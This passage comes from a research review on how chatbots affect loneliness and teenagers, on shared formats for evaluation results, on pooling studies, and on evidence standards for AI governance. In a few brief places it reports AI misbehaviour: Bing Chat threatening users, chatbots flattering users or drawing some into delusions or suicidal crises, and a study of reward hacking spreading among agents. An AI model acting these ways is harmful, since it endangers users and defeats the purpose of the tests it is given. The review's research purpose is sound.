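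Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so companionship is unlikely to explain the result. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have sought from AI. The main weaknesses are that everyone knew which group they were in and that the incentives were very different. People could earn $80 in the 14-day group but only $5.71 in the one-day group, and 86 percent of the 14-day group finished the study, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group. Reweighting gave similar results, but it can correct only for differences that Zhao and colleagues measured.

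These findings don't necessarily conflict with *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026), which reports that a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. A conversation can make someone feel better that evening even if the habit of asking a chatbot gradually replaces contact with people. The choice of comparison also matters. In the trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the control group played word games, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

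### Following people for a year

Longer studies mostly lack random assignment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still do so at follow-up, and this continued use was associated with less time spent with other people and lower well-being. But Zhang and colleagues measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. The 63 percent who did not return may also have had different experiences from those who did.

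Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. More social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, but not when they used a broader measure of social connection. On the broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

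Public posts can cover the time before someone starts using a chatbot. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that compared nearly 2,000 Reddit users' posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the companion app Replika. Their posts came to show more signs of loneliness and depression than those of a matched group of similar users. Matching can't rule out that an event such as a breakup both led someone to try the app and affected their posts.

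Even a large change is hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults with depression or anxiety for up to a year. Their depressive symptoms fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks of starting a mental health chatbot, more than nine times the difference in loneliness in the trial of giving up AI. But people often seek help when they feel worst, and some would have improved without the chatbot.

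### Children and teenagers

The participants in the four trials above were adults. Research on teenagers consists mostly of single surveys and self-reports, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, so it can show how common chatbot use is but not its effects. For example, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that almost a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and that most of them had told no one.

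Even estimates of how common a behaviour is can be impossible to compare. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two widely cited figures. One AI developer found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01 percent of messages, while Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported that 72 percent of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. The figures measure different behaviours, one as a share of messages and the other as a share of people.

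Studies also use different age bands. Neugnot-Cerioli defines adolescents as people aged 13 to 18, while a British survey she cites covers ages 9 to 17. The boundaries matter because use rises quickly with age. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot, and nearly three-quarters have by age 13. If researchers published results for each year of age, others could regroup them.

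Studies of teenagers also need to follow up more often than once a year. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for studies that track risk and chatbot use often enough to catch short-term changes within one person. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, which an annual survey could easily miss. Randomly assigning teenagers to a flattering AI companion for a year would be hard to justify, but a trial in which existing users take a break might be acceptable.

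### What the studies recorded

To compare two studies of people, a reader needs to know who took part, what they used, how much and why they used it, and what they would have done otherwise. The adult studies differ on most of these points.

| Study | What people used | Measure of use | Main social outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Time, estimated from chats | UCLA loneliness scale, 8 items |
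| Kirk and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, five versions | Assigned sessions | Loneliness and social connection combined |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Chatbots with three styles | Assigned sessions | Satisfaction with social contact |
| Zhao and colleagues | ChatGPT, May to July 2026 | Self-report, with logs from some people | UCLA loneliness scale |
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI, September 2024 to May 2026 | Self-report | Questionnaire on thriving |
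| Folk and Dunn | Chatbots used socially | Self-report | One question on isolation; broader scale of connection |

Three of the trials used some version of the UCLA loneliness scale, but Kirk and colleagues combined it with a measure of social connection. If they also published the loneliness score separately, readers could compare it directly with the other trials' loneliness scores.

Self-reported use is a poor substitute for logs. Two weeks after the trial of giving up AI, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the other group, but ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. Those 326 people may not be typical, but participants may also have misremembered their use or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

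Questions also have to stay the same for answers to be comparable over time. Zhang and colleagues first asked people to choose one main reason for using chatbots, then a year later asked them to rate several reasons separately. The second set of answers was more informative but harder to compare with the first. The researchers could still compare people's written descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot, which they collected both times.

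### When the product changes during a study

A chatbot may change during a study. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as expressing emotion or claiming personal experiences. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. A person who spends the same number of minutes with a chatbot throughout a year-long study may therefore encounter more of this behaviour at the end than at the beginning.

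Freezing one version of the model is the cleanest remedy. Kirk and colleagues could do this because Llama's weights are public. But freezing makes a long study less realistic, since few people may still use anything like the frozen model by the time the study ends. Researchers also can't freeze a company's app unless the company cooperates.

Logging keeps the study realistic but requires a record of which version each person used and when. The model documentation described earlier would give the dates of updates, but not everyone receives an update on the same day. With this record and a comparison group, researchers can analyse the periods before and after each change.

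The app for Tern 4, the invented model from earlier, switched to a new version on 18 May and began to remember previous chats. Suppose its users' loneliness then rose by 0.10 standard deviations, while loneliness among similar people using an unchanged app rose by 0.06. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the estimated effect of the update is the difference, 0.04. Without the second group, the researchers might have attributed the whole rise to the update.

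They still couldn't tell whether the new model or the memory feature was responsible, because both arrived on the same day. To find out, they could build a small app on Tern 4's programming interface, where the March version is still available, and randomly assign people to the old or new model, with or without memory. Comparing these frozen versions would show the cause, and the year-long logs would show whether the effect lasted in ordinary use.

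### Common tests of effects on users

The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, says psychosocial evaluation is weak because researchers don't agree on what to measure, their tools are new and unvalidated, and they lack shared infrastructure, including access to real conversations. As a result, most teams define terms such as "emotional dependency" and write scoring rules from scratch. They also tend to measure what a chatbot says, such as how much it flatters users, because measuring its effect on people takes longer and costs more. They usually query the model directly instead of through the app, so they may not be testing what people use. The organization is setting up a steering group and building a prototype evaluation.

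Common Sense Media already assesses products for young people. Its *AI products need a key benchmark* compares the method to crash tests for cars. Specialists in child development and mental health help write the standards, and human testers then try to provoke failures in long conversations based on situations young people face. The organization is automating parts of the process with outside partners. The method has an advantage over most model tests because it examines the products children actually use.

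The iRAISE Lab, a two-day workshop that Neugnot-Cerioli describes, brought together companies and child experts to study how chatbot replies shift from those of a tool to those of a companion in realistic teenage scenarios. In an invented example, a teenager says that nobody at school likes them. A tool-like reply could help plan a conversation with a classmate, while a companion-like reply could promise that the chatbot will always be there. This approach suits general chatbots, which can become companions in private even if their makers didn't intend it. But the scale from tool to companion rests on expert judgment, and Neugnot-Cerioli says that consultations don't replace empirical evidence.

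Nobody has established how a chatbot's score on a youth test relates to a teenager's friendships, whereas engineers know roughly how the force on a crash-test dummy relates to injury in a person. Kirk and colleagues rated commercial models and their own trial versions on the same scale. The typical 2025 model fell between the neutral version and the moderately warm one, which produced the most attachment. A similar trial could check whether products with better youth scores lead to better outcomes.

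### Simulated users

Testing long conversations with people is slow, so some researchers have a second model play the user. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated people aged 3 to 29 talking to six models for 30 days. It combined 24 kinds of risk with three levels of psychological vulnerability, for a total of 12,960 simulated days across the six models. Software updated each simulated person's psychological state as the days passed, and a judge scored the chatbot's safety from 0 to 4.

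Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety. Their evidence is the share of trials in which the running average was at least as high as the first day's score. This share starts at 100 percent by definition, and by day 30 it averaged 47 percent across the six models. However, a model that never became less safe could produce almost the same figure. Suppose its score each day is equally likely to be 3 or 4. Half the trials start at 4, and their average drops below that as soon as a 3 appears, while the other half start at 3 and never fall below it, so the share ends near 50 percent. Comparing the average score on each day would better test whether safety declined.

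Even with a better statistic, simulated users would not be evidence about people. If a simulated teenager withdraws from her friends, it is because a model wrote that she did, based on its training and instructions. The simulation can therefore repeat a common belief about chatbots without testing it. Simulated users can also drift on their own, as the simulated patients with eating disorders did over a few neutral exchanges. Simulated users are still useful for finding dangerous replies that nobody should test on a real child, and for choosing which scenarios to study further.

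### How models judge human cooperation

Chatbots may also affect people who never use them, by influencing how users judge others. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 43,200 short stories in which one person helps or refuses to help another. Given the second person's reputation, good or bad, the models had to assign one to the first. Nearly all rated helping a good person as good and refusing as bad, but their ratings differed when the second person had a bad reputation.

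Pires and colleagues then put these norms into a mathematical model of a population. At each encounter, one member can give another a benefit worth five times what the helper loses. Members can help everyone, nobody, or only those with good reputations, and they tend to copy successful strategies. The table shows how often members help under four standard norms when everyone shares the same view of each person's reputation.

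| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Encounters with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, so it produced the most cooperation. But when members formed their own opinions without sharing them, cooperation under its norm fell almost to zero. If Ana thinks Ben is bad, Carl thinks he is good, and Dina refuses to help him, Ana will approve of Dina and Carl will not, so their disagreement about Ben leads to one about Dina. Image scoring avoids this because it ignores Ben's reputation.

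Instructions changed the models' norms, but not always helpfully. When Pires and colleagues told some of the models to maximize cooperation, those models moved towards image scoring. In the simulated population, that norm works well when opinions are private but produces less cooperation than simple standing when opinions are shared.

No people took part in the study, which assumes that everyone consults the same model and fully adopts its verdict. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Grok 2, are now old. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) notes that most research on people handing decisions to AI measures intentions or self-reported use rather than behavior. An experiment could test how far people follow a model by showing them its verdicts on other players before they decide whom to help with real money. Randomly assigning groups to different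 norms would then show whether cooperation changes as the theory predicts.

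## A common format for results and methods for pooling them

To combine studies like these, a third party needs each result in a machine-readable form, with enough detail to show how the researchers got it. A score without that detail can mislead. The model LLaMA 65B once had published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. Researchers at Hugging Face traced the gap to the harness, the program that puts the questions to a model and grades its answers. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) call for every score to come with a record of the harness, the settings and the source.

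### From a test log to a shared record

Every Eval Ever is a format and a public repository. It launched in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 commented less formally. The designers kept a field if someone already reported it, most contributors thought readers needed it to interpret or reuse a score, and others could be expected to supply it.

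The table shows how the format could hold the conformity test from Leeds. The temperature is invented, like the rest of the example.

| Block | What it records | Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, and whether they ran the test or copied the score from elsewhere | Independent team, own run |
| Model | Identifier, and the service or software that ran it | tern-4-0302, developer's API |
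| Settings | Temperature, length limit and so on | Temperature 1.0 |
| Result | Measure, range, direction, score, uncertainty | Share of answers changed to match the majority: 0.38, standard error 0.07 |
| Individual answers (optional) | Every prompt, reply and score | 50 prompts and replies |

The format records whether a lower score is better, which makes sense for toxicity but not for conformity, since conforming is sensible when the majority is right.

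Converters read the logs of three common harnesses, including Inspect, so researchers don't have to fill in the record by hand. A validator then checks that the required fields are present and have the right type, but it cannot check that their contents are true. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record. A correction is a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a label, so researchers can still repeat earlier analyses. Both LLaMA scores are therefore in the repository, each with its harness.

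The optional block can reveal errors that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 public tests and compared the new results with the official ones, answer by answer. They matched questions by a hash of their content instead of by number. In a test on matching product listings, both runs had questions numbered up to 1,000 but had no questions in common. An update to a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows from which the harness drew its sample. In a reasoning test, one model's official scores were zero because its answers were all blank. A reader with only the scores would have blamed the model, but the answers were blank because the model had started each one with a line break, which the harness treated as the signal to stop.

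### What the repository contains so far

By May 2026 the repository had about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, translated from 31 reporting formats. About 71 percent came through alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, and papers often leave out the settings. Averaged across the 31 formats, only 23 percent of records give the temperature and 30 percent the sample size. For about 98 percent of all results, nobody can tell which service ran the model.

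A missing sample size is the most serious of these gaps for pooling. A conformity rate of 38 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points if it is based on 50 questions and 0.7 points if it is based on 5,000. Without the sample size, a reviewer doesn't know how much weight to give the result.

The same model can also appear under several names. The repository's list of its most tested models has 610 results for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and 604 for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer on top of the repository that maps such variants to one identifier. Even after this clean-up, 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so in most cases there is nothing to pool. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent about half the time.

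The 25 most common benchmarks in the repository cover subjects such as science, mathematics, coding and following instructions, and none tests whether a model follows social norms. The format could hold the results of NormGym or the Danish dilemmas, but someone would have to submit them.

Adoption beyond the coalition is at an early stage. A converter can now copy scores for four benchmarks onto the pages where Hugging Face users choose models, with a link back to the full record. A work item for Drupal, the website software, proposes the format as the basis for Drupal's test results. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes joint work with the UK AI Security Institute. OpenEval, a parallel project, stores results question by question and has more than 8 million responses from 64 benchmarks.

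### Formats for testing agents

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) standardizes an earlier step, how a tester gets evidence from an agent during the test. It defines three commands, which start the agent, move it forward by a turn, and clear its state before the next test. After each turn the agent returns its answer, a list of the tools it called, and an account of its decisions that its developer is willing to share. The tester can grade these separately and so fail an agent that reaches the right answer with a forbidden tool. The same test can run on agents built with different software, which would otherwise each need their own script. A team could use ECP to run a test and Every Eval Ever to store the result.

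ECP has working code and adapters for four popular agent frameworks, but Wattamwar and colleagues call it experimental. They have not yet shown that it catches more faults than checking the final answer, or that independent versions of it work together. It also represents a group as a single agent. If a planning agent passes work to a writing agent, ECP records this as a tool call and logs only the input, so a researcher studying influence would not see the writing agent's reply.

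*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a record that ties every claim about an agent to evidence. A claim that an agent broke a rule counts as proven only if code or a person decided it and it cites something the agent did. A model judge's verdict never counts as proof, even when several judges agree. The record also separates whether a behaviour occurred from whether it recurred when someone repeated the test. This standard of proof would work well for a norm such as "never delete a shared file", but a person would have to confirm every claim of condescension because code cannot recognize it.

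### What studies of groups and people would need

Every Eval Ever describes one model per record. A reviewer asked about tests in which one model delegates to another, and the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* says support will come later, once the format is more modular. Until then, researchers could put group details in the free-form fields, but two teams would describe the same network in different words, and software could not match the descriptions. The table lists what a group experiment or a human study would need to add.

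| | Group of agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Model, instructions and memory of each agent | Age, country, recruitment, earlier use of AI |
| Exposure | Network, order of interaction, what each agent saw | Product, version on each date, use according to logs |
| Comparison | The same agents alone or in another set-up | What the control group did |
| Independent unit | The run | The person, or the school if whole schools took part |
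| Losses | Crashed runs, unreadable replies | Dropouts from each group |
| Outcome | Rule for deciding that the group has settled | Exact questions and when people answered them |
| Access | Open | Averages open, individual data for vetted researchers |

The ODD+LLM template already includes several of the items in the middle column. A common format would turn them into fields with fixed names and units.

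The comparison and the independent unit matter most for pooling. Most social findings are differences, such as conformity with a majority present minus conformity without one, so the format has to link the two conditions. The independent unit determines how much weight each study gets.

### Pooling three studies

Suppose three studies measure, in standard deviations, how far a majority shifts agents' answers. They find effects of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05, each with a standard error of 0.10. The mean effect is 0.28.

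The simplest way to pool the three results is to assume that the studies all estimate one true effect and differ only by chance. The standard error of the mean is then 0.10/√3 = 0.058, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.17 to 0.40. The assumption fits these results poorly, so the interval makes the evidence for a moderate effect look firmer than it is. Two of the three results lie outside the interval, and the gap between the largest and the smallest is almost four times its own standard error, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

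A random-effects model drops the assumption of one true effect. It treats the result of study i as

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ,

where μ is the average true effect, uᵢ is the amount by which the true effect in that study differs from the average, and eᵢ is chance error. The variance of uᵢ, written τ², measures heterogeneity. Each study gets the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²),

where sᵢ is its standard error. A large τ² makes the weights more equal, because even a huge study covers only one setting.

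The standard errors here are all the same, so τ² is easy to estimate. The three results have a variance of 0.081. Chance accounts for 0.10² = 0.010 of that, which leaves 0.071 for τ². Heterogeneity's share of the variance, known as I², is therefore 0.071/0.081, or 88 percent. The standard error of the mean rises to √(0.081/3) = 0.164. The mean is still 0.28, but its interval now runs from −0.04 to 0.61, which includes an average effect of zero.

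Even this interval is too narrow, because three studies give only a rough estimate of τ². A common correction replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 4.30, the value for three observations, which widens the interval to −0.42 to 0.99. A reviewer should also report τ, here 0.27. If the average and τ were exactly right, 95 percent of true effects in similar settings would lie between −0.24 and 0.80, so in some settings a majority would push agents the other way. I² is less informative about how much effects vary between settings. If each study were four times as large and found the same effect as before, I² would rise to 97 percent although the effects were no further apart.

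### Finding the reason for a difference

The calculation uses three effects and three standard errors. These numbers would be the same whether the studies differed in their models, their prompts or the size of the majority, so no method of pooling them can distinguish between these explanations.

Good records can at least narrow them down. Suppose the study with the effect of 0.60 used the March version of Tern 4 and the other two used the May version, which the developer had trained to keep correct answers under pressure. The two May studies differ by 0.15, about as much as expected by chance. The March result is 0.475, or 3.9 standard errors, above their mean of 0.125, so the average of all three studies, 0.28, describes neither version.

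But this explanation came after the results, and many explanations can fit three studies. Suppose the records contain twelve yes-or-no details that vary at random. Each has a one in four chance of separating the first study from the other two, so about three of the twelve would do so by luck. If the March study also used named answers while the others used a secret ballot, the version and the ballot explain the results equally well. Telling them apart requires testing the March version with a secret ballot while the developer still offers that version.

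### How a pooled estimate goes wrong

Selective publication is the best-known danger in pooling results. Suppose the true effect is 0.10, each study has a standard error of 0.10, and only significant positive results get published. About 17 percent of studies would be published, and their average estimate would be 0.25, or 2.5 times the true effect. Pooling more of them would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A random-effects model can make the bias worse because it gives relatively more weight to small studies, whose estimates must be the most exaggerated to reach significance.

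Agent experiments are especially vulnerable to selective reporting because they are quick to repeat. A researcher can try twenty prompts in an afternoon and write up only the one that worked. If there is no effect and the prompts give independent results, the chance that at least one result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level is 64 percent.

Reviewers can also underestimate uncertainty when many studies use the same models. Five companies made 23 of the 24 AI systems that appear most often in Every Eval Ever, and GPT-4o has more than three times as many results as any other. For example, a reviewer might pool 30 studies of conformity, ten on each of three models, with true effects that vary between models by a standard deviation of 0.25. If the reviewer treats the studies as independent, the standard error of the average is about 0.05. For a claim about language models in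 general, the correct figure is about 0.15, and a hundred more studies on the same three models would hardly reduce it. The reviewer should group results by model, and preferably by model family.

Once a model version is retired, nobody can check estimates based on it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) reports on a software engineering review of 85 papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and supplied their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. A pooled estimate that mixes old and new versions may not describe any model that people can still use. Reuel and colleagues include a field for whether a model is still maintained, but developers don't have to fill it in.

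Baltes and colleagues recommend that every study also test an open model, which would help here because its weights stay available. Suppose Leeds and Turin had both tested the same open model and found conformity of 30 and 14 percent. The 16-point gap would have to come from the set-ups or from chance. If the set-ups affect Tern 4 to the same extent, they account for 16 of the 26 points between its two scores, and the change of version could account for at most about 10.

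### Preregistration and unpublished results

In a preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis, main outcome, sample size and analysis before they collect data. For a group experiment, the preregistration should also include the full population protocol. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) preregistered 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models, so preregistration is feasible even for large programmes.

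Preregistration is easier to fake with agents than with people. A trial with patients takes years, but an agent experiment may take an hour, so a dishonest researcher could run it first and register it afterwards. Registering a plan before the model's release would prevent this, as would having another team collect the data.

Medicine has the longest experience with selective publication and with its remedy, reporting trials in advance. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared published articles with the American drug regulator's files on 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. The published effects were 32 percent larger than those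 in the regulator's files. The comparison was possible only because companies had to tell the regulator about their trials in advance.

Public registries followed, but their use was limited at first. In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse unregistered trials. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of trials on that American registry rose by 73 percent over those months. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large heart and lung trials funded by one American institute. It found a significant benefit in 17 of 30 trials from before 2000, when the registry opened, and in 2 of 25 from afterwards. Registration probably explains part of this drop, because it stops researchers from choosing the outcome that looks best. But nobody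 assigned trials to register or not, and standard treatments had also improved, which made them harder to beat.

Registering a study does not ensure that its results appear. American law requires many trials to report within a year of completion, yet DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* that only 41 percent of these trials reported on time and only 64 percent reported at all. Still, a registry shows which results are missing, which Every Eval Ever cannot currently do because it accepts only completed results. If it also accepted plans, a reviewer could see, for example, that 20 teams had started a conformity study and only three had reported. Submitting a null result should be easy, since the converter needs only the log and nobody has to write a paper.

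Some journals go further and accept a study based on its plan, a format called a registered report. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44 percent of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 percent of ordinary articles. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers may run because they doubt the original finding, so the format does not explain the whole gap. Even so, a 96 percent success rate is hard to believe if researchers are testing uncertain hypotheses.

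### One protocol in many laboratories

Psychologists have also run the same protocol in many places. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein, Vianello and colleagues retested 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, using protocols that experts had reviewed beforehand. Fifteen findings replicated at the usual significance level, and the median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. For most findings, results agreed fairly well across samples, so differences between laboratories could not explain most of the failures to replicate.

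This design also provides a check on ordinary pooling. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) examines 15 topics that had both a pooled estimate from the literature and a preregistered replication in many laboratories. On average, the pooled estimates were almost three times as large as the replication estimates, and three statistical corrections for publication bias did little to reduce the difference. This is a strong argument for collecting new results on AI socialization under a shared protocol before putting much effort into pooling old ones.

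Ten teams could, for example, run the same conformity test on one open model with fixed weights. If their results agreed, that would show the protocol was complete enough to follow. The teams could then divide up the variations, with some changing the ballot and others the size of the majority, and each would also run the original version for comparison. But a flaw in a shared protocol affects everyone who uses it. If ten laboratories had run the naming game with an unshuffled list of names, it would have misled all of them.

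Standard reporting is a smaller step that does not require joint experiments. Baltes and colleagues offer a checklist modelled on CONSORT, the standard for reporting clinical trials. The checklist separates required items from recommended ones, and its 22 authors keep an online version up to date.

### Reviews that stay current

A review of AI research can be out of date by the time it is published. Medical researchers handle fast-moving subjects with living reviews, which they update on a schedule or whenever important evidence arrives. With a common format, software could find new records and recalculate the estimates, while people decide which studies are eligible and how far to trust them. Researchers should also update a review of AI research when a new model version is released, and report a separate estimate for each version before any overall average.

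Updating a review frequently raises the chance of a false positive. If there is no real effect and reviewers test for one at the 5 percent level after each of five equal batches of data, they have about a 14 percent chance of getting at least one significant result. They can set a stricter threshold in advance, or report intervals at each update without claiming to have found an effect. Old versions of the review should stay available so that readers can see what the evidence was when someone relied on the review.

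### Who would host and pay for it

Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good that everyone needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone. Assuming 1,000 short questions per test, they estimate that repeating the runs in their repository would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mostly on the price of the models. Group experiments have many more steps, so they would cost more to repeat, and nobody can rerun a year-long study of a thousand teenagers under the same conditions. The case for preserving data is therefore stronger for social research than for the benchmarks in the repository today.

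Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI currently host the EvalEval Coalition, according to its *Introducing Evaluation Cards*, and the data is stored on Hugging Face's servers. A group of core maintainers reviews submissions and makes the final decision in disputes. They try to reach consensus, and if they vote they record the minority's view. Contributors have earned co-authorship of the project's paper, which is a good incentive for launching the project but a weaker one for checking other people's files for ten years. Reviewers for the Inspect Evals library had to stop examining every test in depth once the library grew too large for its contributors, and the same could happen with a results repository.

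Dependence on a company carries further risks. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to shut down a month later. Hugging Face lets the owner of a model's page hide results that others posted there. The full record stays in the repository, but fewer people will see it, and owners have more reason to hide bad scores than good ones.

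A government body could provide more stability. The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, and a registry that one public library maintains for decades is easier to rely on than one funded by successive grants. The closest equivalent in AI is an international network of government institutes, with members from countries including Kenya, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But writing guidance is a much smaller commitment than running an archive, and governments may change priorities or prefer not to publish results that embarrass a national company.

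Dividing the work would be safer. The coalition could continue to develop the format, since it has the technical contributors, while a public archive or university library keeps a full copy under its own control. Studies of people need a separate host with secure servers and an ethics committee, and that host would release only averages to the open repository. Research funders could pay for the permanent staff and require grant holders to register their plans and deposit their results. Developers could contribute too, provided they have no say over which records stay.

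## How combined evidence could inform governance decisions

Even an up-to-date review cannot tell a regulator what to do, because a decision also depends on how much each possible mistake would cost. A regulator could get from evidence to a decision in five steps:

1. Ask a question narrow enough to answer, such as whether companies must test groups of agents before selling them.
2. Agree on a standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be for each possible decision.
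3. Have people with no stake in the answer review the evidence.
4. Decide, and publish the reasons.
5. Set a date for revision, and name the findings that would bring it forward.

Agreeing on the standard before the review serves the same purpose as preregistration. Otherwise, opponents of a rule can ask for more proof each time new evidence arrives, and supporters can settle for less. The revision date matters because the models studied may no longer be in use within a year or two.

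### How much evidence to demand

Researchers disagree about how high the standard of evidence should be. In a 2024 web article, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. They made a fuller case in *Science* in July 2025.

The *Science* article argues that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Medicine has formal systems for grading evidence, but AI policy has no settled way to decide which findings are credible. The article recommends focusing on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies. For a companion chatbot, this would mean comparing its risks with those of whatever a lonely teenager would otherwise do, but few studies record that alternative.

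It also describes a dilemma. Governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. It proposes that governments gather evidence faster by encouraging testing before release, making companies publish more about their safety practices, tracking harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who break a company's terms of service in good faith. Governments would also strengthen defences that are worth having anyway, such as ordinary cybersecurity. They could also adopt if-then rules, which state in advance how they will respond to a given finding. People who disagree about whether the finding will ever appear can still agree on the response.

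The best-known reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), came before the *Science* article and answers the 2024 version. It argues that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent anyone from collecting it. Existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Slow social effects are also harder to measure than test scores, so a policy based only on existing evidence will neglect them.

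Unprecedented failures leave no evidence until they happen. Casper and colleagues write that nine successful launches led engineers to neglect warnings about the space shuttle Challenger. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since even a shuttle with a 28 percent chance of failing on each launch would have about a 5 percent chance of nine straight successes.

Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research as a way to delay regulation, and that AI companies now employ or fund much of their own field. They point out that the 2024 article did not list five of its authors' company ties. The *Science* article does list its authors' company roles, and it acknowledges the history of tobacco and fossil fuels.

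The reply then separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Ignorance about a risk can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels, because they produce information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that without such duties, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, since a written warning can be used against them in court.

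Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers, but the largest developers had already promised to carry out the most expensive ones. The second is that process rules lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

By July 2025 the two sides agreed on most process measures, though they still differ in emphasis on how much proof a government needs before it restricts a product. Casper and colleagues are also too quick to dismiss the burden of compliance. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from registration "practically negligible". That may be true of registration alone, but 15 duties take real work, and reports produce little knowledge if nobody has time to read them.

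### Different rules need different standards

A simple calculation shows why one standard of proof cannot fit every rule. Let p be the probability that a risk is real, L the loss that a rule would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the rule either way. The rule is worth adopting on its own if

pL > C, or p > C / L.

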